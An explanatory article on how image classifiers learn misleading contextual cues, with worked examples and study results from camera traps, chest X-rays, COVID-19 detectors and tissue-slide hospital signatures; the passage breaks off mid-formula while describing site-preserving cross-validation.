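# How image classifiers carry misleading contextual cues from one deployment environment to another

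## What a misleading contextual cue is

An image classifier is a program that assigns a label to a picture, such as the species of an animal, the presence of a tumor or the type of a vehicle. Developers train it on a large set of labeled pictures, and it comes to rely on whatever patterns in those pictures predict the labels. These patterns can include features of the setting as well as features of the thing being labeled. For example, a classifier might rely on the vegetation behind an animal or the marks that one hospital's scanner leaves on an X-ray. A classifier that relies on the setting can score well where its training pictures were taken and fail elsewhere, because the link between setting and label often holds only in those places.

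### Animals at unfamiliar cameras

Wildlife cameras are well suited to measuring the problem. A camera trap stands at a fixed spot outdoors and takes a picture whenever heat or motion triggers it, so the background barely changes between pictures and no photographer chooses the framing. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) used 57,868 images from 20 such cameras in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained a classifier on images from ten of the cameras, then tested it separately on other images from those ten and on images from nine cameras not used in training. They used the last camera for tuning. All 20 cameras stood in one region, so the local animals and plants were much the same from camera to camera while the background differed.

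The classifier mislabeled 19.06% of the animal images from the known sites and 41.04% of those from the new sites. More pictures from the same cameras would not have closed the gap. In a version of the experiment that used images cropped around the animal, accuracy at new sites rose only from 80.6% to 83.0% to 83.4% as the training set grew from a quarter to half to all of the images from each camera.

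The scenery is a likely cause of the higher error at new sites, because each camera recorded its own mix of species, so the view alone narrowed down which animal it might be. When Beery and colleagues cropped the images to the animal, error fell to 8.14% at known sites and 19.56% at new ones. The gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 11, although error at new sites was still more than double that at known sites. In *Towards Zero-Shot Camera Trap Image Categorization*, Vyskočil and Picek (2024) later tested the effect of the background more directly on the same collection. They trained one type of model on whole images, on cropped animals, and on cropped animals with the remaining background deleted.

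| Training and test images | Accuracy, known sites | Accuracy, new site | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 84.4% | 54.4% | 30.0 points |
| Cropped animal | 89.6% | 75.2% | 14.4 points |
| Cropped, background deleted | 87.3% | 70.8% | 16.5 points |

Cropping also enlarges the animal, which helps at every site. But it added 5 points at known sites and 21 at the new one, so the extra detail probably doesn't account for the whole gain. The background seems to explain about half of the gap for this model. The rest has some other cause, since removing the remaining background did not shrink the gap further. The new-site figures come from a single camera, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

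Beery and colleagues also trained detectors, models that draw a box around each object, and found that locating animals generalized to new sites better than naming them did. The detectors' mean average precision (mAP), the usual score for models that must both find and name objects, fell from about 77 at known sites to about 71 at new ones, where higher is better.

Those numbers are for 2018 models. Current systems usually crop the image to the animal first and build on a foundation model, a large model pretrained on broad data that can be adapted to many tasks. Fergus (2026), in *Standing on Open Shoulders*, measured about 90% accuracy for three such systems on British images from contributors whose pictures did not overlap with the training archive. Accuracy still varies widely between sites. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap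 Species Recognition*, tested a biological foundation model without local adaptation at 546 cameras. Its accuracy was above 90% at 161 cameras and between 50% and 80% at another 162.

### Why a random test split misses the problem

In supervised training, a developer supplies images with their correct labels, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. A model with enough capacity could memorize the labels, so developers set aside some of the images, usually at random, and measure accuracy on them after training.

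Testing on a random split of the images works well against memorization, but it cannot expose reliance on the setting, because pictures from every camera end up in both the training and test sets. The test images show the same clearings and rocks as the training images, with the same species in front of them. Beery and colleagues used a stricter split, separating training and test images from the known sites by day. Even so, accuracy was about 81% at the known sites and 59% at new ones, a drop that testing only at the known sites would have missed.

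*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave the phenomenon the name most researchers now use, "shortcut learning", and illustrated it with a toy task. A small network had to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed. At least three rules fit the training images: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller), or by position. Testing on images with the same arrangement cannot show which rule the network learned, however many images are used.

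The remedy is to keep whole cameras, or whole hospitals, out of training and test on those. In *Eyes in the Wild and Minds in the Loop*, Alsini (2026) reviewed 201 journal articles on automated camera-trap analysis and found that 30% evaluated only on a random split of the same material. Another 62% tested beyond the training data, a share that has not risen since 2020. Where researchers measured the loss in performance, it ranged from about six to nearly seventy percentage points. One detector scored 96% on a leaky split and 26% in the field. Alsini attributes much of the loss to models learning the backgrounds of images.

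### The terms, and a formal version

An *environment* is the place, institution, population and sensor that images come from; in military use, it is a theater. A *distribution shift* is any difference between the images or labels a model was trained on and those it is used on. *In-distribution accuracy* is measured on held-out images from the training environments, and *out-of-distribution accuracy* is measured on images from environments not used in training.

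The *core feature* of an image is the part that shows the object to be recognized, and it predicts the label in every environment. A *contextual cue* is anything else in the image that reflects its setting, such as background, scanner marks or image style. In the standard example, which Geirhos and colleagues also use, the cow's body is the core feature and the grass under it is a contextual cue. A contextual cue is harmless as long as its link with the label holds wherever the model is used. It is a *spurious cue* if it predicts the label in the training environment but not reliably in others. Grass, for example, stops being a reliable cue for cows when some of them are on a beach. *Shortcut learning* is a model's reliance on a spurious cue instead of, or in addition to, the core feature. An older nickname for it is the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany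 that appeared to do arithmetic but, as *The Clever Hans Mirage* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts, was responding to its trainer's involuntary body language.

Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka (2026), in *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection*, state the idea precisely, for a task that has nothing to do with images. In the terms above, their definition has two conditions:

- in training, P(label | core, cue) ≠ P(label | core);
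- in deployment, P(label | core, cue) = P(label | core).

A misleading contextual cue helps predict the label during training, even for someone who already knows the core feature, but adds nothing in deployment. This definition covers only cues that become useless. A cue can also reverse, so that it points to the wrong label more often than the right one. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) includes both cases by calling a feature unstable whenever its relationship with the label changes between environments. This wider definition is more useful in practice because a reversed cue does more damage than a useless one.

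### A worked example

Suppose a classifier has to distinguish two equally common species. In the training environment, the core feature matches the true label in 85% of images, and the cue matches it in 95%. Within each species, whether the core feature matches is independent of whether the cue does.

Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under this independence, an ideal learner adds the log-odds that each feature contributes. The core feature gets a weight of ln(0.85/0.15) = 1.73 and the cue gets ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. When they indicate the same species, the weights add and the learner's confidence is about 99%. When they disagree, the cue outweighs the core feature by 1.21, which corresponds to 77% confidence. The learner therefore follows the cue whenever the two conflict, and the core feature affects only its confidence.

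Based on the training data alone, a classifier should rely on the cue when it disagrees with the core feature. The two disagree in 1,850 of 10,000 training images. The cue is right in 1,425 of those and the core feature in 425, so a classifier that relied on the core feature instead would make 1,000 more mistakes. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) contains a similar general result for a simple linear model: the best possible classifier for an environment uses the environmental features that happen to predict the label there. Real training procedures are also biased toward some cues over others, but shortcut learning does not depend on this bias.

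The learner scores 95% in its home environment, 50% (chance) where the cue is random, and 10% where the cue agrees with the label only 10% of the time. A classifier restricted to the core feature would score 85% in all three environments, so it would look worse than the learner in the home test.

A finer breakdown of the home test results would have given a warning. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes grouping images by label and cue, then finding the group with the highest error. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the subgroup or region where the model does worst. In the example, 5% of the home images carry a cue that contradicts their label, and the learner gets all of them wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero even though its average is 95%. But someone has to know or guess the cue before forming the groups.

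Eastwood and colleagues tested a similar example on synthetic data. Their core feature was 75% reliable everywhere, while the cue was 95% reliable in one training environment, 70% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training produced a model that scored 9.9% in the test, while a method designed to keep only stable features scored 74.9%. Although the cue was weaker than the core feature in one training environment, it was still more reliable on average across the two. A third method, which re-learned the meaning of the cue from unlabeled test data, scored 89.2%. The cue was still informative in the test environment, and the harm came from interpreting it as it had been used in training.

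### Other reasons accuracy falls

A classifier can do badly in a new environment without any misleading cue. At least three other causes produce a similar drop in overall accuracy, and each needs a different fix.

The objects themselves may look different in a new environment. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects ten benchmarks built from real distribution shifts, such as new hospitals and new regions, and one of them covers wheat. Crop varieties and growing conditions differ between countries, so a model that attended only to the wheat could still miss unfamiliar heads of grain. Deleting the background would not help such a model, which needs examples of the missing varieties.

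Accuracy can change between sites because class frequencies change. A classifier that recognizes 95% of coyotes and 60% of bobcats at every site is 91.5% accurate where nine animals in ten are coyotes and the rest are bobcats, but 63.5% accurate where those proportions are reversed. Medical researchers often report the AUC, which class frequencies don't affect. It is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In the 2018 camera-trap study, the overall mix of species was similar at the known and new sites, and Beery and colleagues concluded that it probably did not explain the drop in accuracy.

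The images themselves may also be worse. Beery and colleagues list six difficulties in camera-trap pictures: poor light, motion blur, small or distant animals, bushes or rocks in the way, camouflage, and animals so close that only part of the body shows. All of these remove information about the animal, whatever the background. Robustness to them is separate from robustness to a new setting. Koh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models withstood artificial corruption of images but still failed on images from a different dataset. Poor images and new settings can also compound each other. The detectors in the 2018 study did better on difficult images at sites they had seen in training.

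The medical, photographic, satellite, military and security cases below all involve a loss of accuracy in a new environment. A loss counts as a cue failure only if there is evidence tying it to the setting, for instance that the model does better with the background removed, or that it can predict the label with the object removed. The size of the loss alone is not enough. *WildIng* (Santamaria, Isaza and Giraldo, 2026) reports one of the largest drops in the camera-trap literature. An adapted foundation model scored 84.77% on images from Africa, where its training data came from, and 16.17% on American images. The lighting and species differed between the two continents as well as the background, so the two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

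## Chest X-ray classifiers that recognized the hospital

Chest X-rays carry traces of the hospital that made them. Technicians place metal markers in the frame to label left and right, scanners from different makers render the same tissue differently, and each hospital processes and stores images in its own way. A classifier trained to detect disease can use these contextual cues to improve its accuracy on the training data whenever the hospitals in that data have different rates of disease.

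### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) supplied 112,120, Mount Sinai Hospital 42,396, and Indiana University's patient care network 3,807. They trained a standard image network, DenseNet-121, to detect pneumonia using images from NIH, Mount Sinai, or both. No patient's images appeared in both the training and test data, and the Indiana images were used only for testing. The table gives the AUC of each model on each test set.

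| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The table gives five comparisons between a model's score at the hospitals that supplied its training data and its score at a hospital system that did not. The score at the new system was significantly lower in three of them: the NIH model tested at Mount Sinai, the Mount Sinai model tested at NIH, and the pooled model tested at Indiana. The NIH and Mount Sinai models also scored lower at Indiana than at their own hospitals, but Indiana had only 39 X-rays with pneumonia, too few to distinguish a modest drop from chance.

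The pooled model scored 0.931 on a test set that mixed the two hospitals, but only 0.805 on the Mount Sinai part of that set and 0.733 on the NIH part. Within each hospital, it was about as good as the model trained only on that hospital's X-rays. It did better only when ranking X-rays from different hospitals against each other. The hospital was a strong clue in those comparisons because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of NIH's.

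### How much the hospital alone predicts

Suppose a classifier gives a score of 1 to every X-ray from Mount Sinai and 0 to every X-ray from NIH, regardless of the patient. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of pneumonia-free X-rays that come from there.

To find the AUC of this score, compare a random positive case with a random negative one, counting a tie as half a win. The positive case wins outright when it comes from Mount Sinai and the negative one from NIH, which has probability TPR × (1 − FPR). The two tie when they come from the same hospital, which has probability TPR × FPR + (1 − TPR) × (1 − FPR). Adding the first probability to half of the second gives

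AUC = 1/2 + (TPR − FPR)/2.

Mount Sinai had 14,515 X-rays with pneumonia and 27,881 without. NIH had 1,353 with and 110,767 without. So:

- TPR = 14,515 / 15,868 = 0.915
- FPR = 27,881 / 138,648 = 0.201
- AUC = 0.5 + (0.915 − 0.201)/2 = 0.857

Zech and colleagues applied this ranking to their test images and got 0.861, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.855 to 0.866. This differs slightly from the figure for the whole collection because the test set is a sample of it. Ranking images by hospital alone therefore scored higher than any trained network did within a single hospital.

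The same counts help explain the pooled model's 0.931. About three quarters of the possible pairs of one positive and one negative X-ray come from different hospitals. A model that ranked every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, and ranked the images within each hospital as well as the pooled model did, would score about 0.93.

Some of that may come from Mount Sinai's patients being sicker in general, rather than from recognizing the hospital. A model that used only the lungs would also tend to rank them higher. The other scores in the table give a rough idea of how much this matters. They imply that the Mount Sinai model ranked about 89% of the cross-hospital pairs correctly and the NIH model about 79%, although neither had trained on both hospitals. The pooled model ranked about 98% correctly. Since it was no better within either hospital, the improvement probably came from learning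 how the two hospitals' images differ.

Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the source of an X-ray. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH test images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai, and 96% of those from Indiana. The metal side markers were especially informative, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Covering the markers would therefore leave most of the cue in place.

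A cue can be easy to recognize but nearly useless for predicting disease. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken in Mount Sinai's inpatient wards from those taken in its emergency department without an error in 6,254 test images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colors, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was somewhat more common on the wards, at 41.1% against 32.8%. But most of the images came from the wards, and by the formula above, the department alone predicts pneumonia with an AUC of only 0.51. The hospital was a useful cue because disease rates differed much more between hospitals.

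### Changing the gap on purpose

Zech and colleagues then tested whether that gap caused networks to rely on the hospital. They drew five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and trained a new network on each group. They kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% but varied how the cases were split between the hospitals. In the table, the hospital-only scores come from applying the formula above to each group's rates. Zech and colleagues measured the other scores.

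| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only AUC | AUC on both hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the hospital did not help predict the label, and the network scored about the same at home and at Indiana. As the gap between the rates widened in either direction, the home score rose and the Indiana score fell. A developer who saw only the home scores would have chosen the first network in the table, which was the worst of the five at Indiana.

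The experiment clearly shows that a prevalence gap inflates the home score, since every unequal group scored significantly higher there than the balanced one. It only suggests that the gap also makes a network less accurate on X-rays from other hospitals. Scores fell at Indiana, but with 39 positive cases there, the balanced network's confidence interval (0.645 to 0.819) overlaps the lowest-scoring network's (0.552 to 0.730).

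### COVID-19 detectors

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays very accurately. Because X-rays of COVID-19 patients were scarce, many of these groups took their positive images from one collection and their negative images from another. A network could therefore reach a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, and so an AUC of 1, by identifying the collection without learning anything about the disease. Joseph Janizek, one of the researchers who investigated these detectors, called this arrangement "worst-case confounding" in an article by the University of Washington's Allen School (2021).

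DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way as the published ones. They used two datasets and tested the networks trained on each with images from the other, which came from different hospitals. The first dataset combined COVID-19 images from scientific publications and websites with the NIH collection, which predates the pandemic. They meant the second to be a fairer test, with positive and negative images from the same region of Spain, though still from two separate collections.

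| Training data | AUC on held-out images from the same data | AUC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Web images and NIH | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Two Spanish collections | 0.995 | 0.70 |

The first network lost about half of its advantage over chance (0.5), and the second lost 60%. Collecting both kinds of image in one region did not help. The two Spanish collections covered different years and sets of hospitals. By DeGrave and colleagues' count, 58% of the positive images were taken from front to back, compared with 5% of the negative ones. The rest were taken from back to front.

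To find the cues, the researchers made saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted side markers, arrows, image edges and the diaphragm. The researchers also trained generative networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and the reverse. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the markers and the brightness of the borders. This suggests that a network could detect the disease as well as easier signs of which collection an image came from.

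DeGrave and colleagues found more direct evidence by editing the images. They swapped the side markers between one positive and one negative image. The marker from the positive image raised the network's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image from about one in a million to about 50%. The marker from the negative image lowered the estimate for the positive image only slightly, from over 99.9% to just under 99%. Both changes were much larger than those from swapping random patches of the same size. In another image, moving the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, raised the estimated odds of COVID-19 several hundredfold, although the network still classified the image as negative. These edits show that the network responded to the markers and to positioning, but tests on single images don't measure how often either one decided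 a diagnosis.

DeGrave and colleagues also found that some cues worked in both datasets. In each, patients' positions differed between positive and negative images, so cues may have raised even the outside scores of 0.76 and 0.70. Testing at a new hospital exposes a cue only if the cue fails there.

They concluded that developers should use saliency maps and similar methods before putting a network into clinical use. Such methods seem better at revealing a pattern across many images than at catching a single mistake. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) measured how strongly the maps concentrated on the chest and whether this helped identify wrong predictions. Adding the measure to an error detector that already used the network's confidence raised the detector's AUC by at most 0.011. For one of their two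 networks, the relationship between a plausible map and a correct answer reversed between hospitals.

The COVID-19 detectors probably harmed few patients. DeGrave told the Allen School that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnosed the disease with a laboratory test. At least one of the networks reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether they used it for care or only for research. Better data collection appears to remove some of the cues. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked image collections for differences in sharpness and contrast that could reveal the label. It found both in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated.

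### Chest drains

A cue can also come from a patient's treatment rather than the hospital's equipment. A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall, and doctors commonly treat it by inserting a tube to drain the air. The tube is easy to see on an X-ray, often easier than the pneumothorax.

Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the NIH collection. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed were in patients without a drain, and then marked which test images showed a drain. The network's AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one, compared with 0.87 overall. When it flagged a pneumothorax, it was right 90% of the time if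 the image showed a drain and 60% of the time if it didn't.

The overall score was misleading because 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had a drain, which meant those patients were already being treated. The network did worst on untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can kill. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues note that the labels were also more accurate for images with drains, which may explain some of the gap.

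Unlike a side marker, a drain would probably remain a useful cue at a new hospital, because hospitals everywhere treat a collapsed lung with one. As Zech and colleagues had warned, such a network might generalize well and still be of little clinical use. The cue fails when the network moves from a collection of past X-rays to an emergency department, where patients have not yet been treated. This can happen within a single hospital, and a test on other archives of past X-rays would probably miss it.

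### Corrections made at one hospital

Once developers know about a cue, they can train a network to ignore it. In *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) studied whether such corrections last when the network is used on images from elsewhere. The cues were the patients' age, sex and race, which a network can estimate from an X-ray. They trained 3,456 networks on images from a Boston hospital, using ordinary training and five correction methods. Some of the methods gave more weight to underrepresented groups, and others penalized the network for keeping information about the trait. They then tested the networks on other collections. The study used six collections in all, from the United States, Spain and Vietnam.

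They measured fairness by comparing how often the networks missed disease in different groups. With ordinary training, the miss rate for an enlarged heart differed by about 20 percentage points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those aged 80 to 100. Networks whose internal features held more information about a trait also tended to have larger gaps between groups. For age, the correlation was 0.82 when the task was to recognize an X-ray with no abnormal finding. This suggests the networks used the trait as a shortcut, though a correlation across networks cannot prove it.

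The corrections worked in Boston, where the best of them nearly closed the gap for enlarged hearts and left the overall AUC about the same. At other hospitals, the result depended on the disease and the trait. Yang and colleagues compared each network's fairness in Boston with its fairness elsewhere for 16 combinations of task and trait. In five combinations the correlation was negative, so the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. In three more it was positive but below 0.5. It was 0.98 when the task was detecting fluid around the lungs and the trait was age.

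Overall accuracy carried over much more reliably. In every combination, networks with a higher AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher AUC elsewhere. A hospital that checked only a corrected network's AUC could therefore miss that the gap had returned.

Moving a classifier to a new hospital can also create a gap in error rates between groups of patients. Yang and colleagues trained a network at Stanford to recognize X-rays with no abnormal finding. At Stanford, it mislabeled sick men and sick women as healthy at nearly the same rate. On the Boston images, that error rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men. The researchers recommend choosing networks that hold less information about patients' traits, because these were often fairer in new places than the networks that had looked fairest where they were trained.

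### Foundation models and edited X-rays

Most of the networks discussed so far are of an older type, trained on one or two collections. Newer foundation models for chest X-rays are trained on images from several hospitals and often on radiologists' written reports. Pooling hospitals makes it more likely that the training data include cases where a cue fails to predict disease, but the cue remains if disease rates still differ between the hospitals, as the pneumonia study showed.

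In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested two foundation models, Ark+ and Google's ElixrB, and two conventional networks on X-rays edited with the tool of the same name. The tool uses an image generator to add one specified finding to a real X-ray while leaving the rest of the patient's anatomy largely intact. Two radiologists reviewed 800 edited images and judged about 93% realistic. For the six findings the researchers went on to use, the requested finding was present in 89% to 99% of the images.

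The test starts with X-rays whose reports mention no abnormality. The researchers use a tool to add a finding, such as a lung mass, and measure how a model's predictions change for other findings, such as a hernia or pneumonia. If a model recognized each disease by its own signs, its predictions for unrelated findings would change little. All four models changed their predictions for findings the researchers had not tried to add. To make the models comparable, Cooke and colleagues converted each prediction to its rank among the model's predictions for the whole collection. ElixrB had some of the largest shifts, with its predictions of pneumonia and of fluid in the lungs (edema) rising by 58 to 75 percentile points. Ark+ was the least affected, but an added mass still raised its predictions for all the other findings by 20 to 58 points. The models seem to have learned that patients with one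 abnormality often have others.

Some of that response was justified. When the tool added other findings, it often enlarged the heart too. The radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the images for most of these findings, and in 92% of those meant to show edema, so a model that predicted an enlarged heart in those cases was correct. The edits may also have introduced changes that radiologists cannot see, and the reviewers had no unedited images for comparison. The shifts are strong evidence that the models confuse findings with one another, but the exact size of the shifts is unreliable.

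Cooke and colleagues also used edited images as training data. They trained a network on NIH images plus 136,000 synthetic ones and compared it with an existing network trained only on NIH images. On a Spanish collection that neither network was trained on, the new network's AUC was higher for five of six findings, by 0.01 to 0.11, and lower by 0.01 for the sixth. Within NIH, the gains ranged from 0.03 to 0.19. The new network relied less on unrelated findings, but it tended to make the opposite mistake and miss one disease when another was present. Removing a shortcut was not the only difference in its training, so the gains may also have other causes.

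Broader training data did more for accuracy at the Spanish hospital. Ark+, a foundation model whose training included none of that hospital's images, beat the new network there on five of the six findings. For pneumonia, its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.69 for the new network. Yet Ark+ still responded to an unrelated mass, so a model can rely on a cue and still perform well at a new hospital, as the COVID-19 detectors did.

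The chest-drain problem may also be smaller in newer models. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) tested MedCLIP, a model pretrained on X-rays and medical text. They left the pretrained model unchanged and trained a simple classifier on its outputs to detect pneumothorax in the NIH images. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a gap of 0.03, compared with the 0.17 Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found.

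That comparison is shaky because the drain labels for patients without pneumothorax came from an automatic system that made mistakes. When Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images, they found drains in three that the system had labeled as having none. Such errors mix the two groups and could hide a larger gap between them. In the model's later layers, its confidence also diverged between images with and without drains. Earlier researchers had produced this pattern by adding artificial marks to training images, and Pedersen and colleagues took it as a sign that the model still used the drain.

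### Differences in labels and patients

One objection to the cue explanation is that, besides their scanners, hospitals differ in how sick their patients are and in the rules they use for labeling X-rays. Either difference could lower a network's score at a new hospital even if the network looked only at the lungs.

This reply is strong for the single-hospital models in the 2018 study. A model trained only on NIH images could not have used the hospital's identity to predict the label, because every image came from the same hospital. It could have learned cues that vary within NIH, but the study contains no evidence that such cues caused its drop in performance at Mount Sinai. The labels and patients, however, differed a great deal between hospitals. Zech and colleagues counted a Mount Sinai X-ray as positive whenever the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser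 rule than the one at NIH or Indiana. Most of Mount Sinai's images came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's came from outpatients.

The scores show that the NIH test set was harder than Mount Sinai's. The Mount Sinai model's score fell by 0.085, from 0.802 at Mount Sinai to 0.717 at NIH, but the model trained at NIH scored only 0.750 there, a lead of 0.033. The NIH model's score fell by 0.055 when it was tested at Mount Sinai, which understates its disadvantage, since it scored 0.107 below the local model there.

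The reply is much weaker against the pooled model. Its score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 at Indiana, but 0.815 is slightly higher than its scores within Mount Sinai and within NIH. By that measure, it performed about as well on Indiana's X-rays as on those from its own hospitals. Comparisons between hospitals had inflated the pooled score, and the advantage disappeared when all the test images came from one place. The experiment with altered disease rates supports this account, because it changed the gap in disease rates between the hospitals while keeping the hospitals and their labeling rules the same. The home score rose whether the extra cases came from Mount Sinai, with its looser labels, or from NIH.

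DeGrave and colleagues tested whether differences in labeling explained the COVID-19 detectors' drop in performance. Images in scientific publications probably show clearer signs of the disease than those of ordinary patients who had a positive laboratory test. The researchers therefore relabeled the Spanish images, counting an image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it. The drop persisted, and simpler networks showed it too, so model size was not the cause.

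A classifier's score can also change considerably for reasons unrelated to a change of hospital. In *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024) reported an AUC of 0.76 for a COVID-19 classifier on patients from one institution, but 0.67 on a second group from the same institution, whose X-rays extended almost a year past the first group's. A drop of that size between two hospitals could easily be mistaken for evidence that the classifier had relied on misleading cues from the first hospital.

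A classifier can also score higher at a new hospital if the labels there are more accurate. Chapagai and colleagues (2026) trained two networks on NIH X-rays, which software had labeled from written reports, and tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi, which panels of radiologists had labeled. At Stanford, the average AUC fell from 0.857 to 0.824 for one network and from 0.844 to 0.803 for the other. In Hanoi, it rose from 0.829 to 0.893 and from 0.817 to 0.886. The researchers consider the rise consistent with cleaner labels in Hanoi. If so, labeling errors had lowered the NIH scores, and comparing AUCs between hospitals could hide or exaggerate a real loss.

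The same networks had a more practical problem at Stanford. A network flags a disease when its score exceeds a threshold, and Chapagai and colleagues had set the thresholds on NIH images. With those thresholds, one network detected 42% of edema cases at NIH but less than 1% at Stanford. Its AUC for edema at Stanford was still above 0.82, so it usually scored patients with edema higher than patients without it. A new threshold set on Stanford images would recover many of the missed cases without changing the features the network uses.

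## Tissue-slide classifiers that recognized the laboratory

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by examining thin slices of tissue under a microscope. A laboratory first freezes the tissue, or preserves it in formalin and embeds it in paraffin wax. A technician then cuts a slice, mounts it on glass and applies two stains: hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. A scanner makes a digital image, which developers cut into small square tiles because the whole image is too large for most networks.

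Each step in preparing and scanning a tissue slide leaves traces in the image. *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy* (Howard, Dolezal and colleagues, 2021) explains that freezing and formalin distort tissue in different ways, and that the colors depend on the stain's formula and how long the technician applies it. Scanners differ in calibration and resolution, and image files differ in how heavily they are compressed. Together, these differences give each laboratory's images a signature, a contextual cue like the hospital marks on X-rays. Cropping can remove a metal side marker from an X-ray, but not this signature, because it covers the whole image.

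### Identifying the hospital

Howard and colleagues studied The Cancer Genome Atlas (TCGA), a public archive of over 20,000 slide images from many hospitals. For each of six cancer types, they trained a network to identify the hospital that submitted a slide. The average AUC ranged from 0.964 for one type of lung cancer to 0.998 for one type of kidney cancer. Hospitals treat different patients, but a network given only clinical information, such as age, ancestry and tumor stage, had an average AUC of 0.623.

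Even a network that has never trained on tissue can detect the laboratory's signature. *Biased data, biased AI* (2023) used the outputs of a network trained on non-medical images to identify which of more than 140 institutions a TCGA slide came from, with 70% accuracy.

Developers commonly try to remove the signature by correcting the stain. Normalization recolors all slides to look alike, while augmentation randomly changes the colors during training so that a network can't depend on them. Howard and colleagues tried several versions of each. Converting the slides to grayscale made the hospital hardest to identify, but the average AUC for identifying it stayed above 0.85 for every cancer type under every normalization method.

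Texture helps explain why classifiers could still recognize the hospital after color normalization. Normalization reduced some of the color differences between hospitals but had little effect on statistics that describe how the brightness of neighboring pixels varies. Removing texture as well would risk losing information about the tumor. Converting slides to grayscale doesn't fully hide a difference in stain either. In a simulation using slides from one hospital, the researchers shifted the hue, saturation and brightness of 23 slides by up to 5% and left 46 unchanged. A network told the two groups apart perfectly, and its AUC was still 0.934 after grayscale normalization.

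### Keeping each hospital on one side of the split

In TCGA's breast cancer slides, hormone receptor status, a common gene mutation and three-year outcomes all differed significantly between hospitals. A classifier could therefore use a hospital's signature as a shortcut for predicting them, as classifiers used the hospital to predict pneumonia in chest X-rays. Randomly splitting the slides into training and test sets would not expose this shortcut.

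Howard and colleagues therefore compared a random split with one that kept each hospital's patients together. Both used cross-validation, in which researchers divide the data into groups called folds, test on one fold after training on the others, and repeat until every fold has served as the test set. Their method works as follows:

1. Count the patients with and without the trait at each hospital.
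2. Calculate the ideal fold. With three folds, it would contain a third of the patients with the trait and a third of those without it.
3. Assign every hospital to exactly one fold, choosing the assignment that brings the folds closest to the ideal.
4. Train on two folds, test on the third, rotate, and average the three AUCs.

In step 3, an optimization program minimizes

Σ over folds c and classes f of (Σₛ mₛ,c nₛ,f − N_f/k)²,

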